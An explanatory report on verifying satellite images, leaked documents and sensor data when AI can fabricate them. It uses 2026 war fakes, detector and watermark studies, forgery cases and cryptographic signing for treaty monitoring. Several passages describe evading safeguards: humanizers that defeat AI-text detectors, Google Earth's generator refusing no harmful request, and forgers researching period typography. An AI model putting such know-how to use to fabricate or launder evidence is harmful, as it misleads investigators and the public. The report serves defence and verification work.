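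On the first day of the war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had completely destroyed an American early-warning radar in Qatar. The *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite images that supposedly showed the radar before and after the strike. According to DW's *Fact check* (2026), the post had over 950,000 views.

The "before" image was a genuine Google Earth picture of a different place, the US naval base in Manama, Bahrain. DW matched it to a capture dated 10 February 2025, down to the positions of individual vehicles. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reported that a row of parked cars stood in identical positions in the "after" image. Two photographs taken a year apart would almost never show a whole row unchanged, so the match showed that someone had made the second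 picture from the first. In the MH17 investigation, parked vehicles had also helped to show that a Russian image was older than its label.

*Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026) noted that the "after" image also had extra buildings at its top and bottom edges. Google's detection tool found a hidden watermark indicating that Google's AI had generated all or part of the image.

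Exposing the fake did not show that Iran's claim was false. Iran had hit the base in Bahrain, and genuine images show different damage there from the damage in the fake. On 3 March, Lead Stories (2026) examined another fake picture of the Qatar radar and found no confirmation of the strike. But *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck* (Beaule, Charalambous and Inal, 2026) cites Sam Lair, a researcher at the centre that had analysed Russia's MH17 images, who identified debris beside the real radar and water left over from firefighting in a satellite image taken the same day. These signs support a claim that the radar was damaged, but not that it was completely destroyed.

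Other fakes had cruder faults. An image of aircraft silhouettes painted on the ground had gibberish coordinates. Another showed a burning Qatari refinery with every explosion at nearly the same stage. It came from an account impersonating MizarVision, a Chinese company that publishes only on Chinese platforms.

### When suppliers withheld the real images

Planet Labs, an American company with a large fleet of imaging satellites, normally releases its pictures within hours. In March it began delaying images of the Middle East by 96 hours, then extended the delay to two weeks. The company said it wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to choose targets (Al-Monitor, 2026). On 4 April, Planet said it would withhold images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely at the US government's request (Shakil, 2026). Its competitor Vantor did not share images of US military sites.

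Iranian state-affiliated media regularly published high-resolution images of damaged American bases. The Washington Post's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026) identified the locations in 128 of them and compared each image with pictures from Sentinel-2, a European Union satellite system, and with Planet's images where available. It verified 109 images, set aside 19 because the comparison was inconclusive, and found no sign that Iran had manipulated any of them.

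Neither side in the war controls Sentinel-2, which makes it a good independent check, but its images are much coarser. They might confirm that a hangar burned down without showing whether an aircraft was inside. The reporters allowed for this by counting only one damaged structure wherever they lacked a high-resolution image, even if the Iranian picture seemed to show several.

Authentic images can still give a misleading overall impression, because Iran chose which ones to publish and had little reason to show its misses. But the Post also found ten damaged structures in Planet's images that did not appear in the images Iran published. Dismissing all Iranian images because of the *Tehran Times* fake would have meant rejecting at least 109 genuine ones.

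It is unclear how far the restrictions have eased since then. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East images. But Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) summarised a November *New York Times* report that restrictions had spread to wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. Protecting troops is a legitimate reason to delay releasing images, but an indefinite delay also withholds the images that would expose a fake.

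### Google Earth's image generator

On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator to the web version of Google Earth. Users could zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there. *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026) suggested rebuilding Pompeii or adding a cabin beside a lake. Google withdrew the tool the next day. A caption in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) gives the launch date as 30 June, but the article's text and Google's announcement give 30 July.

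Google had said that it prevented people from creating images on harmful topics. Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, asked for images of a nuclear plant in Iran and a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater, among other things. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR for *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). The Federation's author put a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one.

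Google told Axios (*Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*, 2026) that the generated images carried watermarks and did not appear to other Google Earth users. That protected the map itself, but anyone could post a screenshot elsewhere. Jake Godin, a researcher at Bellingcat, predicted that a simpler process would lead to more fakes. This is more plausible than a popular X account's claim of "immediate, catastrophic" damage to the credibility of satellite images, which seems exaggerated. The tool was available for about a day, and the *Tehran Times* fake shows that people could already combine Google Earth with an image generator.

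The Federation also worried about governments hiding real sites. The Russian mapping service Yandex once blurred more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey, and the blurring revealed their locations. A government could instead ask a mapping company under its influence to redraw a new missile silo as something harmless. Suppliers have sold altered images before, as when a Dutch company sold the Federation a doctored picture of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands.

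### How the images are made

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which are trained to remove random noise from pictures. They can then make a new picture that fits a written description by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

Someone faking an event at a real place will usually start with a genuine photograph. Some AI tools can redraw a selected area, such as one roof, and leave the rest unchanged. Others redraw the whole picture and may make changes the user did not request, which could explain the extra buildings in the *Tehran Times* image.

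Researchers foresaw that AI could be used to fake satellite images. In *Deep Fake Geography?* (2021), the geographer Bo Zhao and colleagues used an older kind of image generator to make a neighbourhood of Tacoma, Washington, look like Beijing. In *Deepfake Geospatial Information* (2023), Glaser still knew of few malicious examples. By then, Glaser's team had laid out an imaginary nuclear power plant with video-game software and used AI to make it look like a satellite photograph, to find out whether synthetic images could help train and test monitoring systems.

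### Checking an image against the world

The best way to test a suspect image is usually to compare it with other images, because the forger does not control them. An earlier picture can reveal the image the forger worked from, and another supplier's picture from the same day can show what was there. During an attack on the airport at Niamey, in Niger, Vantor used its own images to help show that pictures of a burning terminal were fake. Analysts should compare suppliers from different countries, since one government can restrict or influence several companies at once.

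Analysts can also check the shadows in an image. The length of a shadow is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, and that angle can be calculated for any place, date and time. At midday in Manama the sun is about 49 degrees above the horizon on 10 February and about 56 degrees on 28 February. A mast 20 metres tall would cast a shadow of about 17 metres on the first date and 14 on the second, a difference that a sharp image would show. But a forger could avoid a mismatch by starting with a photograph from the same week of an earlier year. The analyst would then have to look for added objects that lack a matching shadow.

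If an image comes with a satellite's name and a time, analysts can calculate whether the satellite was in the right place, as Langbroek did for MH17. They can't do this if the publisher names no satellite, and the test becomes less useful as the number of satellites grows. By 2023, Planet could photograph some places up to 12 times a day, so a forger has many plausible times to choose from. But more satellites also give investigators more genuine images for comparison, and on balance the growth probably helps investigators more than forgers.

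Radar satellites send microwaves to the ground and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. A collapsed building reflects the signal differently from an intact one. A forger could also fake a radar image, but could not easily put it into the archive of the company or government that runs the satellite. Radar is less useful for confirming small details, such as a scorched patch on a roof.

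### Hidden watermarks

Google's watermark, SynthID, consists of tiny changes to an image's pixels. People cannot see the changes, but software programmed to look for the pattern can detect them. Google said in May 2026 that it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026).

The watermark is strong evidence that someone used Google's AI on an image, but it does not show what they changed. A newspaper might have used the AI to sharpen a genuine photograph. An accused government could exploit this by running an incriminating image through Google's software, circulating the marked copy and declaring the original a fake. The best rebuttal would be the supplier's unmarked original.

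Failing to find a watermark proves much less. As Gizmodo pointed out, SynthID covers only images made with Google's tools, and a forger can use another company's. Detection can also fail on Google's own images. BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* reported that van Ess ran pictures from the Google Earth tool through a Google checker, which found no watermark. BBC Verify got Gemini, Google's chatbot, to misidentify its fakes as real.

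Glaser argued that it would be better to mark authentic images than synthetic ones, and that a camera could mark a picture as authentic by signing it when taking it.

### How well detectors work

Automatic detectors look for statistical traces that generators leave in an image. Detection can be easy if the generator is known. In *TerraDiT* (2026), a very simple neural network trained on the output of one generator distinguished that generator's satellite images from real ones with 93% to 99% accuracy. But an investigator usually does not know which generator a forger used.

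Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, tested that harder case at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They trained five detectors on a new collection of real and AI-generated overhead images, then tested them on images from the same sources, on fakes from generators the detectors had not seen, and on fakes from new generators together with real images from new sources.

| Detector | Accuracy on familiar generators and sources | Accuracy on new generators | Accuracy on new generators and new real sources | Likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict in the last test |
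|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% | 4 |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% | 10 |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% | 2 |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% | 4 |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% | 2 |

The last column follows from the error rates that Arndt and colleagues published. In the hardest test, AIDE flagged 79% of the fakes but also 18% of the real images, so it was about 4 times as likely to flag a fake as a real image (79/18). If an analyst thought there was a 10% chance that an image was fake, a flag from AIDE would raise that to only 33%. DINOv3-sup had almost the same accuracy, but it wrongly flagged only 7% of real images, which made its flags more than twice as strong as evidence of a fake.

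False alarms are a particular danger in a compliance dispute. Co-Spy flagged 46% of the genuine images from unfamiliar sources as fake, probably because their cameras and processing differed from those in its training data. A detector could therefore wrongly flag a genuine, incriminating photograph from a little-known satellite, and the accused government would quickly publish the result.

Detectors trained on outdated fakes also do badly on newer ones. Those trained on an older collection scored 98% or more on similar images but only 45% to 64% on the new images, where guessing would score 50%.

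Finding the altered part of a real photograph is a separate task. Arndt and colleagues scored programs on it from 0 to 1, adding credit for altered pixels found and subtracting it for false alarms. The program TruFor scored 0.95 on an older set of altered images after training on that set, but only 0.27 on the new set. Training on the new images raised the latter score to 0.80.

Detectors for ordinary images show the same weakness, along with some progress. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) found that detectors with reported accuracies above 95% did much worse in realistic tests. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) introduced a detector that scored between 95% and 98% on realistic collections, where most others scored 46% to 75%. If it does as well on satellite images, detectors could become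 much more useful to investigators. It may not, because overhead images differ from ordinary ones. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) noted, for example, that many existing detectors rely on facial cues such as blinking and skin texture, which satellite images lack.

### Who can be fooled

The Federation of American Scientists thought a redrawn missile silo would deceive people who rely on public maps, but not another country's military intelligence. A government with its own satellites can photograph the site again, and fake images online do not affect those photographs.

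But many governments lack good satellites. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, argued that the Gulf states still cannot collect enough imagery of their own, despite the steps they have taken since the war began. Turkey, by contrast, has a satellite with a resolution of 0.7 metres. Governments with and without satellites vote on the IAEA's Board and the OPCW's Executive Council. Those without them must rely on an ally, a commercial supplier or the verification body. Voters at home who believe a fake may press these governments to act before any of those sources has replied.

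The IAEA has analysts who can examine a suspicious picture, but it also draws on open sources, where anyone can plant false material. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, an Oak Ridge report, describes how the agency uses machine learning to sort satellite images and scientific publications. It lists AI-generated information and manipulated satellite images among the risks. This warning, like the earlier one in *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, describes a danger rather than a known case of deception.

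The agency is best protected when it orders an image directly from the satellite's operator, because few people handle the file. It is more exposed when analysts or software collect images from news sites and social media. A fake found there might waste inspectors' time or lead them to ask a government a baseless question, although the agency's rule of validating every item should stop it from going further. Withheld images may be a more immediate problem. The *New York Times* warned that the restrictions could hamper monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme, and inspectors already lack access to the bombed sites. It is unclear whether the restrictions cover images the agency orders.

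Godin also expected more governments to call real satellite images fake. The experiments by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno paired real scandals with invented responses from the politicians. Such denials helped the politicians when people had read about the scandal, but were largely ineffective when people had watched a video. The denials did not reduce general trust in the media, which is some reason to doubt the gloomier predictions about public trust.

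Those experiments did not test satellite images. People can watch a video of a politician and judge it for themselves, but most need an analyst to tell them that a grey rectangle is a missile shelter. A satellite image may therefore be almost as easy to deny as a written report. Video could also become easier to deny as convincing fakes become more familiar.

A denial is riskier when others can check it. In The Washington Post's article, an American military spokesperson disputed that the bases were extensively damaged but gave no specifics. Claiming that Iran had invented the damage would have been much harder, because European satellites had photographed the same bases.

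## AI-generated documents and what forensic examination can catch

An analyst can often check a suspicious satellite image against another satellite's picture of the same ground, but there may be nothing similar to compare a leaked document with. The journalist Casey Newton had this problem in January 2026, when a supposed engineer at a food-delivery company sent him fake evidence made with AI.

### A badge and an 18-page paper

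According to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the hoax began with an anonymous post accusing an unnamed delivery app of cheating its drivers. The post claimed that the app gave each driver a "desperation score" and hid better-paid orders from those who seemed to need money most. It received 86,000 upvotes. When Platformer's Casey Newton asked the poster for proof of identity, the poster sent a picture of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next morning, an 18-page technical paper marked "Confidential" that described the scoring system.

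The paper fooled Newton at first. Its charts and formulas looked like those in real AI papers, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that they were nonsense. The charge was also plausible, because delivery companies had mistreated drivers before. Newton wrote that for most of his career, such a paper would have seemed credible largely because it would have taken so long to make. A language model can now write one in minutes, so its length and detail are much weaker evidence that it is genuine.

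Newton became suspicious when the source would not suggest any colleagues who could help explain the paper. He uploaded the image of the badge to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which can detect the company's hidden watermark. Gemini's output indicated that Google's AI had made or edited most or all of the image. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source ended the conversation. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company then read the paper and found mistakes. The engineer said that real companies describe experiments in narrowly focused documents and do not put sinister plans in writing.

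The watermark was the best evidence, but it existed only because the forger used Google's tools. The refusal to name colleagues was weak evidence, since a real whistleblower might want to protect them. The engineer's method would work on more forgeries because it requires only the text and a reader who knows the industry. Even a layman might have noticed that the paper supported every accusation in the post, including some unrelated to the scoring system. Denials from Uber Eats and DoorDash added little, since a guilty company would have denied the story too.

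### Tests on a paper original

If Newton had received a signed sheet of paper, an examiner could have tested physical features that a language model does not control. Chemists can separate an ink into its dyes and compare them with a reference collection, which may show that the ink went on sale after the date on the page. In 1983, West German scientists helped expose the supposed Hitler diaries by finding a whitening agent in the paper that manufacturers had not used until the 1950s.

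An examiner can tell laser printing from typewriting under a microscope. Many colour laser printers add faint yellow dots that encode the machine's serial number and often the time of printing. Handwriting leaves dents in the sheet underneath, which an examiner can reveal by giving that sheet an electric charge and dusting it with toner. A forged memo might carry dents from the forger's practice signatures.

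Handwriting comparison depends more on judgment. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin and colleagues, 2022) reports 7,196 conclusions from 86 practising examiners. The examiners wrongly attributed samples from different people to the same writer 3.1% of the time, and samples from the same person to different writers 1.1% of the time. A minister's signature may be harder to judge, because it is short and a forger can practise it.

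The comparison samples must also be genuine. Several handwriting experts authenticated the Hitler diaries partly because the same forger had written some of their comparison samples. In a compliance dispute, the accuser or the accused state may supply the samples, so investigators should collect some from a third party, such as a foreign ministry that has received letters from the official in question.

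Paper tests can also fail. An intelligence service could print AI-written text on old letterhead stolen from the right office. It would also need ink of the right age, because some solvents in ballpoint ink evaporate noticeably for months after signing. All this takes much more work than writing the text, so few pranksters would attempt it.

### The Bush service documents

Newton had been wary of forged leaks since 2004. On 8 September that year, during the presidential election campaign, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* presented memos about George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard. Bush's late commander, Jerry Killian, had supposedly written them in 1972 and 1973. The memos suggested that Bush had disobeyed an order to take a medical examination and that Killian was under pressure to improve Bush's record.

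Within hours, bloggers objected that the memos looked as if they had been typed in a modern word processor. The letters had different widths, whereas most office typewriters of the time used the same width for an "i" as for an "m". The typeface resembled Times New Roman, and one memo had a small raised "th" after a number, which Microsoft Word inserts automatically. When people retyped the text in Word with the default settings, the lines broke in the same places.

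Defenders of the memos replied that some typewriters had produced letters of different widths since the 1940s, and that genuine Guard records contained a raised "th". Each feature alone was therefore weak evidence of forgery, but the combination was much stronger evidence because hardly any office machine of 1972 could have produced every feature, while Word did so by default. Peter Tytell, a typewriter specialist, concluded that nobody had typed the memos on a typewriter in the early 1970s.

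CBS had only copies of the memos. Its source, the retired Guard officer Bill Burkett, said he had burned the originals, so no one could test the ink or paper. Repeated copying had also blurred the letters enough for people to argue over the typeface. Even a perfect signature match would not have shown that Killian signed the memo, because forgers can paste real signatures into photocopies. An outside panel appointed by CBS reported in January 2005 that it could not say definitively whether the memos were authentic.

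Some of the better evidence about the Killian memos came from people who knew the office. One memo, dated August 1973, described pressure from a senior officer who had retired the year before. Killian's former secretary, Marian Carr Knox, said she had not typed the memos but that they reflected what Killian thought at the time. If she was right, the memos were forged but partly accurate.

The typographical evidence was strong because the forger apparently used a word processor's standard settings. A forger today could ask a language model which typewriters the Guard used in 1972 and choose a matching font. Typography would still expose careless forgers, but passing a typographical check would be much weaker evidence that a page was authentic.

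### Tests on a digital file

A digital file contains information that does not appear on the page. Its metadata may give the time of creation, the software and the name of the user. Some programs save changes to a PDF by adding them at the end of the file, so an examiner can recover the earlier version. A different font or an unusual pattern of compression may show where someone replaced a word.

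Anyone can change metadata, and a file created from scratch has no edits to find. Honest leakers also cause anomalies, for example by resaving a file or deleting metadata that might identify them. A file creation date later than the date on a letter may only mean that someone scanned the letter later.

People who judge a document by its appearance are bad at detecting edits. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, started with 47 genuine bank statements, tax forms and similar documents. AI agents replaced the owner's name, address and account numbers but kept the layout and amounts, producing 134 forged PDFs. Three experienced loan reviewers, who did not know about the changes, made 132 judgements, of which only 14 (10.6%) cited a real sign of forgery.

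The reviewers caught 14 files, all because of numbers that did not match, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. They caught 9 of the 23 files with a mismatch inside a single document, but only 5 of the 78 where they would have had to compare documents, and none of the remaining 31, which had no mismatch. They also thought that some of the forged statements looked edited, but the features they pointed to were present in the genuine ones.

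Three reviewers working for a small fixed fee are a poor guide to what a forensic laboratory could do. Ren and colleagues also included no genuine files, so nobody knows how often the reviewers would have raised false alarms, and they published under the name of a detection company. The pattern is still useful to investigators because software could compare every number in a large collection of leaked papers far more reliably than a tired reader could, although forgers can run the same check before releasing the papers.

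Automatic image detectors also perform worse on documents. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how well existing detectors ranked AI-generated pictures above real ones. The average score was more than 7% lower for pictures of documents than for pictures of ordinary scenes. Training the detectors on documents closed only part of the gap.

### What a photograph removes

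Many genuine documents now never exist on paper, so a missing paper original is not suspicious. But without one, there is no ink or pen pressure to examine. If the document arrives as a photograph of a screen or a printout, the examiner also loses the file's metadata and editing history. The photograph has its own metadata, but this describes the phone and the time of the picture, so an authentic photograph can still show a forged page.

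| What the examiner receives | What remains to test | Forgery most likely to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Signed paper original | Ink, paper, printing, dents, handwriting and contents | One on old office paper with a practised signature |
| Original digital file | Metadata, fonts, earlier versions and contents | A new file made with the right software and a false clock setting |
| Photograph or scan | Layout, contents and some signs of pasting | A well-researched text in the office's current format |
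| Retyped text | Contents and style | Almost any well-researched text |

Forgers can present a document in whatever form hides the most signs of forgery. Investigators should therefore ask for the original, but failure to supply it is weak evidence that the document is forged, because an honest source may have had only a few seconds to photograph a screen.

### Checks on the text itself

When only the words are available, an examiner can check them against known facts, the practices of the office and the supposed author's style. Factual errors exposed the Niger papers, but a forger with a language model can now look up most public facts. Office practice is harder to research. A former official may know that a ministry never put two subjects in one memo, or that the supposed author always sent such orders through a deputy. A model can imitate a writer's style well if the forger has enough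 samples, so style is most useful as evidence when the writer's real letters are secret.

Language models also make mistakes, such as inventing references. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) gives examples from government documents. At least six of the 67 academic citations in South Africa's draft AI policy were invented, and dozens of footnotes in an American government health report contained a leftover marker from OpenAI's software. Both documents were authentic, so signs of careless AI use do not prove that a document is forged. George knew of no public case in which AI-generated citations had undermined a nuclear assessment.

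### AI-text detectors

Software that detects AI-written text has a similar limitation. It learns from examples of human and machine writing, scores new texts, and flags those that score above a threshold. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 academic abstracts and on versions that an AI model had rewritten. They then ran the texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors.

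| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| 306 original abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| 336 original abstracts from 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| The 2023–25 abstracts after an AI model improved the prose | 80% | 49% |
| New abstracts that the model wrote from the 2023–25 articles | 97% | 85% |
| All AI versions from 2023–25 after the humanizer | 3% | 4% |

The first row is impressive because none of its 306 texts could have been written with a modern language model, and none were flagged. The true false-alarm rate is therefore probably below about 1%. The flags in the second row may be false alarms or may reflect real use of AI. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts but only 2% of the chemistry abstracts.

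Other tests found differing rates of false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found very few from these detectors on essays written before ChatGPT. On real web pages, however, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found a false alarm rate above the 1% for which the detectors' thresholds had been set, apparently because website templates triggered them. Official letters may cause the same problem, since they also contain a lot of standard wording. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found high rates of false alarms even for Pangram under some definitions of AI text.

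AI detectors may be especially likely to wrongly flag the work of people writing in a second language. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Schnell cautions that this may not apply to current detectors, but non-native speakers would write many of the documents in an international dispute.

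Even a perfect AI detector could not establish whether a document is authentic, because an official can use AI to write a genuine memo and a forger can write a false one by hand. Suppose a government's officials use AI to improve 30% of their memos, and a detector flags 80% of those and none of the rest. It would flag 24% of genuine memos. Suppose also that four in five forgers use a humanizer, which cuts their chance of being flagged to 4%, while the fifth submits raw AI text, which the detector flags 97% of the time. It would flag about 23% of forgeries. Because the two rates are nearly equal, a flag would not help an examiner tell forgeries from genuine memos.

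A detector is more useful when a document is supposedly old. No official could have written a memo with a language model in 2003, so a reliable finding that a memo with that date was AI-generated would be strong evidence of forgery. Investigators would first have to make sure they were testing the original words and not a machine translation.

### Evidence from outside the file

A forger has less control over records that other people hold. Email is the best example, because many mail servers add a digital signature to each message they send. The signature follows a standard called DKIM and covers the text, any attachments and usually the sender and date. To check it, an examiner needs the complete message and the public key, which the sender's organisation publishes.

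A valid digital signature on an email can disprove a false claim that the email was forged or altered. In 2016 some Democrats suggested that emails WikiLeaks had published from the account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, might not be genuine. The security researcher Robert Graham showed that a disputed message carried a valid signature, which meant nobody had changed it after it left the server. Such checks also help when a leak mixes real and forged emails, because investigators can confirm messages one by one. Platformer reports that Russian military intelligence leaked such a mix before the French presidential election of 2017.

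A valid signature shows which organisation's server sent the message, but not who typed it. A screenshot does not preserve the signature, and a missing signature proves little because some servers do not sign messages. After a leak, a guilty government could also publish its old secret key, which would let anyone sign a forged message, and then claim that the leaked message was forged this way. Investigators could rebut this claim if a trusted third party had recorded the signed message before the key was published.

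Investigators can check a document's contents against other records. If a leaked order shows Norland buying chemicals abroad, the supplier should have an invoice, the bank a record of the payment and the shipping company a delivery note. As with Niger, a missing entry in the sending office's register would prove little. But a matching entry would be strong evidence that an incriminating document is genuine, because Norland would have no reason to invent the entry.

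### Proposed American court rules

American courts have been considering who should have to prove that a disputed item is authentic. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what its presenter says it is, and one witness is often enough. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a draft Rule 901(c) for cases where the other side alleges that someone used AI to fabricate the item. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence to support that allegation. The side offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic.

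The committee had not approved this draft by its October 2026 meeting and was keeping it ready in case courts needed it. It had found few cases. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had seen anyone challenge audiovisual evidence as a deepfake. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. In a Texas case, an informant's fabricated recordings led to the indictment of an innocent person. The fabrication became public only when the informant was sentenced, and it is unclear whether AI was involved.

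A separate proposal, Rule 707, would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. It would probably apply to a detector's result indicating that a memo was AI-generated. The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025 but decided in May 2026 not to advance it. A redraft would normally require an expert to explain how the system works. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the AI rules.

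The current system may require more of judges and jurors than they can do. Three law professors argue that it assumes, without stating it, that people can tell real media from synthetic media well enough (Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). At the October meeting, a product director at Meta told the committee that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from real media.

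These rules would not bind the IAEA or the OPCW, but requiring some evidence before taking a claim of forgery seriously would reduce the liar's dividend. The committee's adviser has suggested that gaps in the chain of custody or a missing original file could support a challenge. Almost every genuine leak has both, so a guilty government could easily meet that requirement. A verification body should instead ask the accused state for more specific evidence, such as genuine letters from the same office that contradict the leaked one.

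### When the answer is "undetermined"

One impossible feature, such as an ink that did not exist on the date of the signature, can prove that a document is forged. Examination can still catch forgers who are careless, who must produce an old paper original, or who describe transactions that outsiders recorded. It is much harder to show that a document is genuine, because a good forgery may also pass every test.

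Passing a forensic examination is stronger evidence that a document is authentic when the tests catch more forgeries. Suppose that tests on a paper original catch 80% of forgeries and wrongly reject 5% of genuine documents. If a document has a 50% chance of being authentic before the tests, passing raises that to 83%. If the examiner has only a photograph and would catch 10% of forgeries, with the same rate of wrong rejections, passing raises it to just 51%.

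In the second case the examiner should report "undetermined", because governments might read "no sign of forgery" as confirmation, even though the phrase would be accurate. A short, unsigned memo that arrives as a photograph will often be undetermined, especially if the accused state controls the only archive that could confirm it. Investigators can still use such a memo to decide which sites to visit or which suppliers to question.

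## Digital signatures on sensor data and images

The designers of a monitoring system can decide in advance how to prove where its records came from, whereas an examiner who receives an anonymous photograph of a memo can only look for signs of forgery. In the 1970s and 1980s, mathematicians at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on how to prove the origin of data from seismometers that would detect nuclear tests.

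### A seismometer in the other side's soil

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. If each could bury seismometers on the other's territory, a treaty could set a much lower limit, perhaps ten kilotons or even one. But both sides had a reason to falsify the data. The host, the state where the seismometer was buried, could replace the record of an explosion with a record of quiet ground, and the monitor, the state that received the data, could fabricate a record of an explosion.

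Adleman and Rivest (1978), in *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design*, explained why ordinary encryption did not solve this problem. Engineers apparently knew how to make the buried device tamper-proof, but its data still had to cross Soviet territory. If the Americans encrypted the data, the Soviets could not read it and might suspect that the device was also sending spy data. One proposal was for the Americans to hand over each month's key at the end of the month, but that was apparently too long to wait, and exchanging keys more often created its own risks.

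### Why a shared secret cannot settle a dispute

Gustavus Simmons, who led Sandia's mathematics department, gave a simple example in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) of how a secret key protects data. The sender adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits. The receiver decrypts them and checks that the zeros are there. A forger without the key who sends 64 random bits has a 1 in 65,536 chance (2⁴⁸ divided by 2⁶⁴) of passing this check.

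A shared secret key stops outsiders from forging records, but anyone who can check a record with the key can also forge one. A host that has the key can therefore create an undetectable forgery, and so can the monitor if only it and the sensor have the key.

Suppose the monitor accuses Norland of a secret test and produces a record that passes the check. If the monitor invented the record, Norland cannot prove it, a problem Simmons described in *Authentication codes that permit arbitration*. If Norland did carry out the test, it can still claim that the monitor invented the record. An outside judge can tell that no third party tampered with the data, but still has to choose between the two governments' accounts.

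### Hashing and signing, step by step

Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced in 1976, makes digital signatures possible, because nobody can practically work out the secret key from the public one. Omura (1990), in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, explained the procedure, which for a seismometer would work like this:

1. The seismometer computes a hash of its record, a number of fixed length that serves as a fingerprint. Finding two records with the same hash is virtually impossible.
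2. It applies its secret key to the hash. The result is the signature, which it sends with the record.
3. The recipient computes the hash of the record that arrived, and uses the public key to recover the original hash from the signature.
4. If the two hashes match, the record came from the holder of the secret key and has not changed since.

A example with small numbers shows how the RSA signature scheme, which Adleman and Rivest invented with Adi Shamir, works. The primes 3 and 11 are multiplied to get 33, the secret key is 7, and the public key is 3. If the hash is 4, the signature is the remainder when 4⁷ is divided by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check it by dividing 16³ by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original hash. Someone who altered the record would change its hash and need the secret key to sign it again. Here the secret key is easy to find, because anyone can factor 33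 into 3 and 11 and calculate the key from those factors. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are extremely hard to factor.

In Adleman and Rivest's version, the secret key stays inside the seismometer and Russia receives the public key, so Russia can read the data but not forge it. Omura described a seismometer that would send its signed data to both governments and perhaps to the United Nations.

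### Keys that no single party controls

In that version the United States generates both keys. An American official could keep a copy of the secret key and use it to sign an invented explosion. The signature would protect the United States from Russian tampering but not Russia from a false charge. A government could also disown a genuine record by claiming that a defector had stolen the key. One remedy is for the device to generate its own key after both sides have inspected and sealed it, so that nobody has a copy.

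Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, proposed linking two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. In the simplest version, every party supplies a signing unit, and an outsider accepts a record only if all the signatures are valid. A 1970s American system for monitoring missile silos used a related idea, passing each message through a Russian encryption device and then an American one.

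| Arrangement | Who could forge a record | What a valid record proves to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key known to the host and the monitor | Either of them | No stranger made it |
| Secret key known only to the monitor and its sensor | The monitor | The host did not make it |
| Public-key signature, with a key the monitor generated | The monitor, if it kept a copy | The host did not make it, and anyone can check this |
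| Separate signatures for every party | Only all of them together | Neither side made it alone |

Simmons wrote that in such a system no data had to be kept secret from anyone, and that arbiters could be "logically persuaded" that the data were authentic. The accuser can show that the host did not tamper with a record, and the host can reject any record that lacks its own signature.

He called this "a complete technical solution", which is true only if the sensor works and any cheating involves the data itself. With just two keys, Norland may also be able to discredit a genuine record by publishing its own secret key, as a government could after an email leak. A third key controlled by another party would prevent this, because the monitor would not have it. So would a device that never releases its keys.

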